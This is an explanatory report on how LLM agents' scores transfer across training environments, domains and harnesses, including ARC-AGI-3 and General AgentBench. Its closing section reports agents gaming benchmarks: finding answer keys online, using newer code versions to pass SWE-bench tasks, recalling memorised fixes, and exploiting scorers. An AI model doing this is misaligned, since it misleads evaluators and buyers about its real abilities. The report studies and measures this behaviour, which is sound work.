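| | Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | **49.8%** | 13.0% |
| | ScienceWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | **38.2%** |

Training the 20-step model in ALFWorld raised its success rate there by 47.2 points but cut its WebShop success rate from 34.4% to 15.2%. Its held-out success rate fell by an average of 9.5 points. The warmed-up model's held-out success rate fell by an average of 4.4 points, with drops in all 12 held-out combinations.

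However, the models had already seen some of these "held-out" environments. The 20-step model had just trained in WebShop, so part of its loss there comes from forgetting that training, and its 15.2% success rate is still far above the original model's near-zero rate. The warmed-up model had seen examples from every environment except Sokoban.

The fairest tests of a new environment are Sokoban for both models and ALFWorld for the 20-step model. In Sokoban, the 20-step model's success rate barely changed, and the warmed-up model's fell by 2 to 5 points. In ALFWorld, the 20-step model lost 15.0 points after training in WebShop and 5.3 after training in Sokoban, so some of the damage was to skills it had never been tuned on.

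### What makes a training environment useful?

Liu and colleagues propose that two properties of a training environment help an agent keep its skills in other environments. *State information richness* is how much text the agent has to read at each step to find what it needs, measured in characters. *Planning complexity* is how hard it is to plan a long sequence of actions, measured by the average number of steps per attempt. The last column below is the warmed-up model's average change in the other three environments.

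| Trained in | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Average held-out change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 points |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 |

The two environments with the smallest losses each have long states and long attempts. WebShop's attempts are shorter, and ALFWorld's states are about half as long.

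With only four environments, many other explanations would fit just as well, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative. Their measure of planning complexity is also flawed, because it counts each failed attempt as 50 steps. The warmed-up model failed about 86% of Sokoban puzzles, so failures alone would account for about 43 of the 44 steps. The measure therefore mostly reflects how often this model fails, and it could fail for reasons unrelated to planning.

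A simpler explanation is that agents forget more when they learn more. ALFWorld training produced the largest held-in gain and the largest losses elsewhere, and ScienceWorld training produced the smallest. To check this explanation, Liu and colleagues trained the Sokoban agents for 300 steps, until their held-in gains exceeded those of the ALFWorld agents. The warmed-up Sokoban agent succeeded on 36.9% of WebShop tasks, compared with 30.5% for the ALFWorld agent. But the two were about equal in ScienceWorld (9.7% and 10.0%), and so were the 20-step agents in WebShop (15.8% and 15.2%). The size of the held-in gain doesn't fully determine the loss, but these results are weak evidence that Sokoban is a better training environment.

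### Adding irrelevant text

Liu and colleagues also tested state information richness directly by adding irrelevant text to the agent's observations during training. They added mentions of extra objects, such as a greasy mug, in ALFWorld, advertisements and unsuitable products in WebShop, and descriptions of objects the player couldn't reach in Sokoban. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same, and only about half of the attempts had the extra text.

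With the extra text, held-out success rates rose in 11 of 15 combinations, fell in 3 and stayed the same in 1, with an average gain of 2.8 points. For the 20-step model trained in ALFWorld, success rose from 15.2% to 23.8% in WebShop but fell from 14.0% to 11.2% in Sokoban. The extra text usually reduced the loss in held-out performance, but in 14 of the 15 combinations the agent still did worse than before its 150 steps of training.

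Liu and colleagues see this as causal evidence for their explanation. It shows that changing the observations can affect transfer, but the benefit may come from learning to ignore distractions rather than from processing more useful information. A version with extra *relevant* text would help distinguish the two. They didn't run a similar test for planning complexity, because it is hard to change without changing the task.

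### Warm-up data and written reasoning

The warm-up helped preserve performance in the environments it covered. After training in Sokoban, the 20-step model's success rate in WebShop fell by 19.4 points, while the warmed-up model's fell by only 4.3. Only about 4% of the warm-up examples were WebShop attempts, and these included failures. Even a small amount of unfiltered experience may therefore help a model retain a skill.

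The warm-up left out Sokoban, and performance there became more vulnerable to later training. Training in WebShop cut the warmed-up model's Sokoban success rate from 14.1% to 9.0% but left the 20-step model's almost unchanged. Developers can include the environments where an agent will work in the warm-up if they know them in advance, but otherwise they may protect some skills at the expense of others.

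Written reasoning had an even larger effect in some cases. The agents normally wrote out their reasoning before each action. When Liu and colleagues turned this off during training and testing, the warmed-up model trained in ALFWorld succeeded on 1.0% of WebShop tasks, compared with 30.5% with reasoning. It still gained 51.3 points in ALFWorld. An agent can evidently learn to do well in one environment without written reasoning, but what it learns may be useless in another.

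Agents trained in WebShop or ScienceWorld were exceptions in Sokoban, where they did better without reasoning. The comparison also has no scores for the starting models without reasoning, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from training. A model that never trained in ALFWorld might also do badly in WebShop without reasoning.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

One study found small average gains and the other found losses. The choice of environments can't be the whole explanation, because the studies disagree even about the pair they share:

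| | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Llama, 20-step | Llama, warmed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in ALFWorld, tested in WebShop | +6.6 | +5.7 | −19.2 | −7.8 |
| Trained in WebShop, tested in ALFWorld | +9.9 | −2.4 | −15.0 | −4.9 |

The baseline explains part of the difference in the first row, because the 20-step model had earlier WebShop training to forget and the Qwen models did not. Scoring may explain more of it, since the Qwen study gives partial credit in WebShop and Liu and colleagues count only complete successes. Neither reason applies to the second row, because both studies score ALFWorld as pass or fail, and neither the Qwen models nor the 20-step model had earlier tuning there.

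Warm-up training can't explain the disagreement either. The Qwen models had none and usually improved, while the Llama model got worse both with and without it. The warm-up changed which environments' scores declined and by how much. Reliance on lists of available actions, the proposed cause of the BabyAI result, is also unlikely to explain the Llama losses, because Liu and colleagues' prompts give the permitted actions in all four environments.

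The amount of forgetting varied greatly between the studies. When the Qwen 7B model trained fully in WebShop and then in ALFWorld, its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.0. The 20-step model trained in the same two environments in the same order and lost more than half of its WebShop success rate. Skills may last longer after thorough training, but the studies also used different models, prompts and training settings.

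The data can't distinguish between these remaining explanations. Running Qwen2.5-7B in Liu and colleagues' setup, or Llama-3.1-8B in the other one, could do so. Until someone runs such a test, it is reasonable to expect a large gain in the training environment, but not to predict whether performance in other environments will rise or fall.

### Do more training environments help?

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* also trained the 7B model in one environment and then another, covering all 20 possible ordered pairs. The model kept most of what it had learned. Its score in the first environment fell by an average of 2.0 points during training in the second, and by at most 9.3.

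Agents trained in two environments in sequence scored higher in the second environment than single-environment agents in only 5 of the 20 cases, and averaged 2.3 points lower. The paper's statement that they match or exceed single-environment agents is therefore generous. Learning two environments in sequence worked well, but training in the first usually gave no head start in the second.

In the three environments they had never practised in, these agents gained an average of 3.8 points over the untrained model, barely more than the 3.4 points gained after training in one environment. Training in ALFWorld alone raised the BabyAI score from 67.0 to 72.9, and training in WebShop alone raised it to 79.2. Surprisingly, training in ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered it to 49.7, while the opposite order raised it to 76.3.

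The researchers then trained agents in all five environments, either one after another or in a random mixture. The two methods gave similar overall final scores, although agents trained in sequence sometimes lost more of their skill in ALFWorld and SearchQA. These results are useful to a developer who knows all the environments in advance, but they can't show how well the agents would handle a new one, because the researchers held none out for testing.

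Training on more domains doesn't guarantee transfer either. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 40,000 planning problems from ten domains. Each problem lists the possible actions, the conditions for using them, the starting situation and the goal. The model must write a complete plan, and a program checks whether every action is allowed and the plan reaches the goal.

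The model wrote valid plans for 82.9% of new problems from the ten training domains but solved none of 500 problems from two unseen domains, Rover and Briefcase. Its plans for the unseen domains usually had correct syntax and few forbidden actions, but they looped or wandered without reaching the goal. The model had therefore learned something about how actions work that carried over to new domains, but the all-or-nothing scoring did not measure this.

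Belcamino and colleagues tried replacing meaningful names with arbitrary symbols, shortening the plan format, and rewarding the model for valid plans instead of training it to imitate a reference plan. None of these changes produced a valid plan in the unseen domains. They caution that they tested only one small model on two domains. The task is also less forgiving than most agent tests, because the model writes the whole plan without seeing the result of any action. A WebShop agent, by contrast, can notice when its search returns the wrong products.

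The web agents of Lù and Reddy transferred much better. Their 9-billion-parameter model, trained to imitate Gemini 3 Pro on WebArena's six sites, improved as follows:

| Test | Before training | After training | Untrained 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (training sites) | 31.0% | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| ServiceNow, basic tasks | 33.3% | 51.5% | 57.0% |
| ServiceNow, longer tasks | 2.2% | 9.7% | 18.9% |
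| VisualWebArena | 28.5% | 33.9% | 37.4% |

The gain was larger on ServiceNow's basic tasks than on the training sites. The shared BrowserGym interface may have helped, since the agent, unlike one moving from BabyAI to WebShop, did not also have to deal with new kinds of action.

The last column shows a limit to this transfer. After training, the 9B model matched an untrained 27B model from the same family on WebArena's familiar sites. On ServiceNow, which was new to it, it still trailed the 27B model by 5.5 points on basic tasks and solved only about half as many of the longer ones. A buyer who compared only WebArena scores would have missed this difference.

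The training method could be another reason for the strong transfer. Imitating a much stronger model exposes an agent to good reasoning and actions that it might never find by trial and error. But Belcamino and colleagues also used imitation, so imitation alone does not explain the transfer.

### Practice can narrow what an agent tries

Developers can also train an agent directly in an unfamiliar environment. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement fine-tuning often raised pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, but lowered pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds.

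"Unseen" here means that the environment's text is unlike the model's pretraining data. The paper measures this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between for each piece of text. A Sokoban board drawn in symbols had a perplexity of 164, even though each square can hold only one of seven symbols. The descriptions in ALFWorld and WebShop had perplexities of 6 and 12. In those two environments, pass@1 and pass@8 rose together.

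For Qwen2.5-1.5B in Sokoban, training raised pass@1 from 16.3% to 25.6% and lowered pass@8 from 47.3% to 34.0%. An invented set of 100 puzzles shows how this can happen:

| | Puzzles the agent can solve | Chance per attempt on those | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 33% | 16.5% | 48% |
| After training | 34 | 75% | 25.5% | 34% |

The trained agent is more reliable on 34 puzzles but can no longer solve 16 others. This can also hold back further training, because an agent that never solves a puzzle has no successful attempts to learn from.

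Chen and colleagues trained each of four small models in Sokoban and in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid safely. Pass@1 rose in all eight cases, while pass@8 fell in six, once by less than half a point. In Sudoku, however, the 1.5B model's pass@1 and pass@8 both fell to zero. Most of these results come from single training runs.

Clearer observations helped a lot. When Chen and colleagues added the coordinates of the player, box and target to the Sokoban board, the 1.5B model reached a pass@1 of 52.7% and a pass@8 of 53.9% after training. Liu and colleagues had also switched to coordinates, because their Llama model made no meaningful progress with the original grid. So when a model seems unable to learn a new environment, part of the problem may be how the harness describes it.

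Chen and colleagues raised pass@1 further to 59.8% and pass@8 to 69.5% by first teaching the model to describe the current board and predict the next one. This step needs correct descriptions of each state, which a simulator can supply but a real website may not. The step did not help in a different game. After the agent trained in Sokoban, its pass@1 in FrozenLake was 15.9%, compared with 17.2% for the untrained model, and its pass@8 was unchanged at 49.2%.

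### Would larger models transfer better?

All the models trained in these experiments are small, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Within that range, larger models did not consistently gain more. The two Qwen2.5 models had almost the same average held-out gain, although one is more than twice as large as the other. In Lù and Reddy's study, the gain on ServiceNow's basic tasks grew from 2.5 points for a 2B model to 11.2 for a 4B model and 18.2 for the 9B model. Neither result is a sound basis for predicting how much a frontier model would gain.

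Larger models often start with broader abilities. Without any training by Chen and colleagues, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS-20B had a pass@1 of 45.8% and a pass@8 of 84.4% in Sokoban. Their best 1.5B agent had a higher pass@1 but not a higher pass@8. A model that already performs well in many environments may need less transfer from training, but it also has more skill to lose.

A developer's benchmark scores for a finished model can't show on their own whether training in one environment helps in others. If an agent does well on a new website, the skill may come from pretraining, from agent training elsewhere or from practice on similar sites. Isolating the effect of agent training would require comparing scores from before and after it, with the same harness, in environments kept out of training. Developers could run this test on their own large models, since they have the earlier versions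 and know what was in the training data.

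## How much does one agent's performance vary between domains and harnesses?

Anyone with access to a finished frontier model can run it in several domains and compare the scores, though only its developer can compare the model before and after a round of training. An evaluator can also test a *harness shift*, which keeps the model and tasks the same but changes the tools, memory or instructions around the model. Changing the domain or the harness can have large effects, and published comparisons often change both at once.

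### Time horizons in other fields

METR's own time horizons come mainly from software, machine learning and security tasks. In July 2025, METR estimated horizons for nine existing benchmarks from scores that others had published.

For benchmarks with only an overall percentage, METR fixed the slope β at an assumed 0.6 and searched for the horizon at which its logistic curve predicts that percentage.

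A hypothetical benchmark shows when this assumption matters. Suppose people need 1 minute for a third of the tasks, 4 minutes for another third and 16 minutes for the rest. If an agent scores 60%, its estimated horizon is about 7 minutes with β = 0.6 and about 6 minutes with β = 1. If it scores 95%, the estimate is more than 3 hours with β = 0.6 but only 1 hour with β = 1. Both estimates at 95% are extrapolations, since no task in the benchmark takes more than 16 minutes.

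METR estimated that the best models of early 2025 had time horizons mostly between 50 and 200 minutes for software, competition mathematics and science questions, and that these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on WebArena and on OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer from screenshots. A model with a 100-minute horizon for software would have a horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes for computer use.

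Poor mouse control may explain part of this gap. OSWorld examined 550 failures and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them, even though the agents had often planned the right steps. METR points out that this might not explain the low scores on WebArena, where agents could read the page's underlying structure.

The computer-use estimates are among the least certain. METR took OSWorld's task lengths from recorded demonstrations. It had only overall scores, so it could not check how steeply success rates fall as tasks get longer. Public leaderboards also mix agents with different harnesses. METR describes any single benchmark's result as fairly noisy and puts more weight on the pattern across all nine benchmarks.

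These levels are now out of date. Computer use was roughly two years behind the other fields and improving about as fast. At that pace, agents would reach a horizon of one to two hours for computer use in about early 2027. In one sign of rapid progress, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol beat the video game Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. The model also won a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after its knowledge cutoff. Individual wins don't provide a success rate, so they can't be converted into a time horizon. METR still expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

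### The same tasks with a longer list of tools

METR's comparison changed the tasks and often the harness too. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), Li, Ming and colleagues kept the tasks fixed and ran ten models on them in two settings. The 496 tasks came from seven benchmarks covering web search, coding, reasoning over long documents, and tool use.

In the domain-specific setting, an agent had only the tools made for the benchmark being run. In the general setting, called General AgentBench, it had the tools of every benchmark in one list and was not told which domain the task came from. The list alone took up about 64,000 tokens. A program sent each tool call to the right server, so an agent answering a search question could also run code or use a customer service tool, whether or not that helped.

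The table gives the plain average of each model's seven benchmark scores.

| Model | Domain-specific | General | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.4 | 45.9 | −25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.4 | 48.0 | −1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.7 | 42.0 | −10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.6 | 35.1 | −20% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.5 | 39.0 | −10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.7 | 30.5 | −29% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.8 | 31.5 | −25% |
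| GPT-OSS-120B | 36.3 | 25.4 | −30% |
| Qwen3-Next | 35.8 | 32.6 | −9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.4 | 28.8 | −8% |

Li and colleagues report typical drops of 10% to 30%. For several models, their own averages differ from the plain averages. Their averages show a 7.0% drop for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and put GPT-5 first in the general setting. But in their text they call Sonnet 4.5 the strongest model in that setting, which agrees with the plain averages.

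The questions in MathHay, a set of mathematics questions about long documents, need no tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score still fell from 61.3% to 24.0% when the prompt included the shared instructions and a long list of tools. GPT-5 scored 64.0% in both settings, but its score on the customer service benchmark τ²-Bench fell from 60% to 32%, so the change can affect a model in one domain but not in another.

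Ordinary long-input benchmarks would not have predicted which models would lose the least performance in the general setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average on three such benchmarks (68.8, compared with 48.8 for Sonnet 4.5), but it lost far more than Sonnet 4.5 did.

The extra tools sometimes helped. Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 16.2% to 23.1% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, and from 45.0% to 56.9% on WebVoyager, which tests everyday web tasks. Li and colleagues attribute such gains to tools borrowed from other benchmarks. In one example, an agent with only web search spent six turns looking for a language model on the Hugging Face website and found little more than a one-line description. An agent with the full list of tools found one that searches Hugging Face directly and used it to retrieve the complete record.

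Sonnet 4.5's average stayed stable despite large changes in both directions. For example, its score on the tool-use benchmark MCP-Bench fell from 96.1% to 72.9%, so a buyer who needed only that kind of work would have seen much worse performance.

Running an agent several times did not reliably make up for the losses. Going from one attempt to four raised the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt by about half on average, but the agents often failed to identify the correct one. A harness that returns a single answer benefits from extra attempts only if it has a good way to choose among them.

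### Games without instructions

General AgentBench gives agents familiar tasks in a less convenient setting. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives them games whose rules they have to discover. The foundation builds benchmarks intended to be easy for people and hard for AI.

In each game, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of five keys, undo a move or select a cell. It gets no instructions from the harness on what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The games don't use letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go", so a player needs little beyond intuitions about objects, space and motion.

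The designers also tried to make the games different from one another (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate programs. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two completed every level without preparation.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If a typical successful person completes a level in *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, the agent earns

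$$S_{\text{level}} = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more in the total. An agent that completed every level of every game with twice as many actions as the person would score only 25% overall, so the total is not a success rate.

There are 25 public games for demonstration, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for a competition. The private games are harder and use a wider range of mechanics, few of which appear in the public ones. As with AppWorld's challenge test, a lower score on them could reflect difficulty as well as novelty. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% in the official results, which exclude the public games.

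When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best official score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, from the news site The Decoder, had first reported a best score of 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. At that time, the scoring compared agents with the second-best of ten human players, a stricter standard than the current one. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). All these scores come from ARC Prize's own minimal setup, now called the Standard harness.

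The foundation attributed Opus 5's lead to better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic could also have trained the model on similar puzzles, since it developed Opus 5 after the game format had become public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as two other recent models, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on that genre of puzzle, although the results can't show what data Anthropic used. A game with new rules may therefore still be close to a model's training data.

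### When the harness forgets

OpenAI blamed part of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on the harness. Sol had to learn a game's rules from experience, but the harness discarded the private reasoning Sol wrote before each action as soon as the action was complete. Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes, but once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

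OpenAI then ran the same model on the same public games with two settings from its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning between actions, and the other summarized old history instead of deleting it (*compaction*). Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's official 30.2%. This comparison favours Sol, because its score comes from the easier public games. The article also reports a response from ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, who objects to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, if testers report the settings and costs.

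ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same interface and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's private reasoning and uses OpenAI's compaction. These are the scores on the semi-private games at four of the six settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
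|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort hardly affected scores with the Provider Adapter, but with the Standard harness, scores varied by 45 points across effort levels, and Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. Perhaps without private reasoning it wrote more of its working into the visible notes, which the harness keeps. This is speculative, but comparing the notes could test it.

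TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the 99.9% was widely compared with Sol's 7.8%, including in TNW's own coverage. The two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

### Does the model or the harness deserve the credit?

Both the model and the harness affect scores on ARC-AGI-3. With the Standard harness, Astra, the newer model, scored 55 points higher than Sol. Switching harness raised Astra's own score by 36 points at maximum effort. With better memory alone (retained reasoning and compaction), Sol reached only 38.3% even on the easier games, well below Astra's adapter scores.

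Dividing Astra's 99.9% into a share for the model and a share for the harness would be misleading, because the harness lets the model keep a theory of the game, but the model has to come up with the theory. The harness's effect also depends on the model's settings. On the log-odds scale that IRT uses, the Provider Adapter added about 3.7 at maximum effort and 5.4 at low effort. These figures are approximate because ARC-AGI-3 scores are not success rates. A formula that gives each harness a fixed bonus, like the one Ge and colleagues used for coding agents, would not capture the difference between effort levels.

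Some harnesses supply strategies as well as memory. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers could not access at the time. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, TR87, but stayed at 0% on another, BP35. Neither game is among the three development games the foundation lists, so on that description the harness transferred to one new game but not the other. It is therefore more accurate to conclude that transfer was unpredictable than to conclude, as the foundation does, that gains from such harnesses do not carry over to unseen games.

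A harness can also score well on public games without any ability to learn. The foundation released one that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human solutions. Strands Agents, a software project, reports 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness. The official score is 30.16%. If the Strands Agents run used public games, the two figures are not comparable.

For a buyer, the relevant score is usually the one for the model and harness they will use together. If their product retains reasoning and uses compaction, the Provider Adapter result is a better guide. A researcher comparing models needs to use one harness for all of them, but that harness can favor models that write detailed visible notes over those that keep their plans in private reasoning.

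A change of harness can also count as a change of environment. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), which studies agent software on ARC-AGI-3, mazes and command-line tasks, treats the task description, the observations and the available actions as part of the environment. Removing images from ARC-AGI-3 or adding a command to Terminal-Bench would therefore create a new environment, even if the task stayed the same. Under this definition, General AgentBench also tests a change of environment, because it changes the available actions. Reports can avoid the ambiguity by listing exactly what changed.

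### One general ability or many separate ones?

If one general ability explained performance everywhere, an evaluator could predict an agent's results in a new domain from its results in old ones. The main evidence for such an ability is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Combined indices such as the Epoch Capabilities Index rely on this pattern to summarize a model's scores on many benchmarks in one number. METR also found that horizons were growing quickly in most of the fields it studied, which is consistent with a general ability.

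But a single number can conceal large gaps between domains. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the index, pointed out in 2025 that people completed about 73% of OSWorld tasks, with a median time of about 112 seconds, while the best AI system completed a little over 40%. At the time, METR's time horizon on software tasks was about an hour. Epoch AI also cites an estimate that chess programs of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days if measured on chess. This estimate is a good reason not to extrapolate from one domain, but it is weak evidence about general-purpose models because it relies on a speculative conversion from playing strength to time, and chess programs can't do anything else.

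*ARC-AGI-3* explains such gaps by arguing that models reason well where their training covered the necessary knowledge and where exact feedback was available. Astra's later scores make a strict version of this claim harder to defend, because the semi-private games were designed to have new mechanics. A weaker version could still hold, since the games are deterministic and have clear goals, and training on similar puzzles could have helped.

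Both sides can be right about their main evidence because correlation ignores level. Suppose three models score 40%, 60% and 80% in one domain and 20%, 30% and 40% in another. The correlation is exactly 1, but every model has lost half of its score. More generally, if

$$S_{\text{new}} = m\,S_{\text{old}} + c, \qquad m > 0$$

for every model, the correlation is 1 whatever the values of *m* and *c*. Knowing that two benchmarks are highly correlated therefore helps to predict which model will do better, but not how well it will do.

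General AgentBench shows a milder version of this pattern. All ten models had lower plain averages in the general setting than in the domain-specific one, but the averages in the two settings had a correlation of about 0.81. The order did change at the top, where GPT-5 led Sonnet 4.5 by 13 points in the domain-specific setting and trailed it by 2 in the general one.

The same idea can be written with the IRT model by adding a penalty $c_d$ for each domain *d*:

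$$P_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_j - b_i - c_d)$$

Here $b_i$ is the difficulty the task would have in a reference domain, for example as predicted from how long it takes humans. Each model has one general ability $\theta_j$, and all models do worse in a domain with a high penalty. METR's estimates for computer use show how large the penalty can be. A horizon 50 times shorter is about 5.6 doublings shorter, which lowers the log-odds of success by about 3.4 if β is 0.6. An agent that completed 95% of software tasks of a given length would then complete about 39% of equally long computer-use tasks.

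This model fits the general-ability view as long as the penalty is about the same for every LLM. If the penalty varies a lot between LLMs, a single ability is not enough to explain their scores. It varied in this way on MathHay, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's score collapsed and GPT-5's did not change.

Correlations between individual benchmarks in the domain-specific setting support the same conclusion. Across the ten models, scores on the two search benchmarks, BrowseComp and WebVoyager, have a correlation of about 0.88, compared with about −0.18 for SWE-bench Verified and MathHay. With only ten models, the true value of the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5, so a moderate positive relationship is possible, but a very strong one is unlikely.

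The correlation between two benchmarks also depends on the range of models tested. A sample that spans several years includes models that are bad at nearly everything and others that are good at nearly everything, which makes any two benchmarks look closely related. A buyer usually chooses among recent models whose general abilities are much closer. Differences in training, tools and harnesses then account for more of the variation in scores, so a combined index is less useful for predicting which model will do best in a particular domain.

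## Why do scores on familiar benchmarks overstate reliability?

An agent can pass a benchmark task in ways that would not help a buyer. It may reproduce a memorized answer, find the answer online, follow a rule its developer wrote for that task, or satisfy the scoring program without doing the job. The developer may also have chosen that agent from many versions because it happened to score well.

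| Cause | How it raises the score | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The agent remembers the solution or looks it up during the test | Disguise the tasks, use newer ones, cut off the web, read the logs |
| Fitting to known tasks | The developer builds rules for the benchmark's tasks into the harness | Read the harness's code, change the website |
| Repeated selection | The developer keeps whichever version scores best | Rerun that version, then give it unpublished tasks |
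| Task format | The tasks are clearer, safer or easier to retry than real ones | Compare the test's conditions with those of the job |
| Exploiting the scorer | The agent triggers a pass without completing the task | Read the logs of successful attempts |

### Remembering the answer

SWE-bench takes its tasks from bugs that the maintainers of public Python projects had already fixed. The agent gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its version of the code passes hidden tests. The report, the fix and the tests are all public, so a model may have been trained on any of them.

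OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for signs that models had already seen the benchmark's problems. For each task, GPT-5 questioned three other models over 15 turns, and a judge model graded how much they revealed beyond what they had been given. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the bug report and the fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment from the code that one fix had changed. OpenAI concludes that every model it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions, but it doesn't say how many.

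In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted the tasks that models seemed to recall. Experts showed a model each bug report piece by piece, without any code, and checked its replies against the hidden solution. Every model showed signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled part of the actual fix or tests on more than 18%. The larger figure includes tasks where a model only named the right file or function, which it may sometimes have guessed.

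Recall doesn't necessarily raise the score, since the agent might have solved the task anyway. To measure recall's effect, Chen and colleagues disguised the projects. They renamed files, classes and functions throughout, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the bug reports, reordered the code within files, and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did.

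| Model | Original success rate | Disguised | Actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11 → 20 |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 20 → 33 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46 → 100 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 51 → 92 |

Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall, which may be why its success rate fell the most. For the other three models, new names alone lowered the success rate by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the bug report lowered it by at most 2 points. In the two models whose actions the researchers classified, more than 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the code. On one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

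The disguise could also make a project harder to understand, because "Query" is a better clue to what a class does than "Ledger". Chen and colleagues checked this on 110 tasks that date from after GPT-5.4-mini's release, so the model could not have memorized them. It solved 17.3% of them with or without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise itself doesn't make tasks harder, but a drop in proportion to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide.

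Some of the lost performance also came from useful knowledge, since a company that works on Django benefits from an agent that already knows Django. For a company with private code, the disguised score is probably the better guide.

### Looking up the answer

An agent with web access can look up a benchmark's answers even if it hasn't memorized them. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 attempts with 9 models on 9 benchmarks. They had a language model search the logs of several benchmarks for shortcuts, and checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, they found eight cases in which an agent had located the answer key on the Hugging Face website or in a paper.

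Eight cases can't have changed the overall results much, and other early counts were also low. Researchers at Scale AI found that search agents retrieved the answer key for about 3% of questions on three well-known question sets. Blocking Hugging Face lowered accuracy on those questions by about 15%, according to Briefly's *Search-capable AI agents may cheat on benchmark tests*, which amounts to less than half a percentage point on the full set.

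The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, searched its past logs in late 2025. It found that OpenAI's o3 had solved 2 of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks by using a newer version of the code. On Cybench, the set of security challenges, it found that three successes by GPT-5 and one by o3 came from answers published online.

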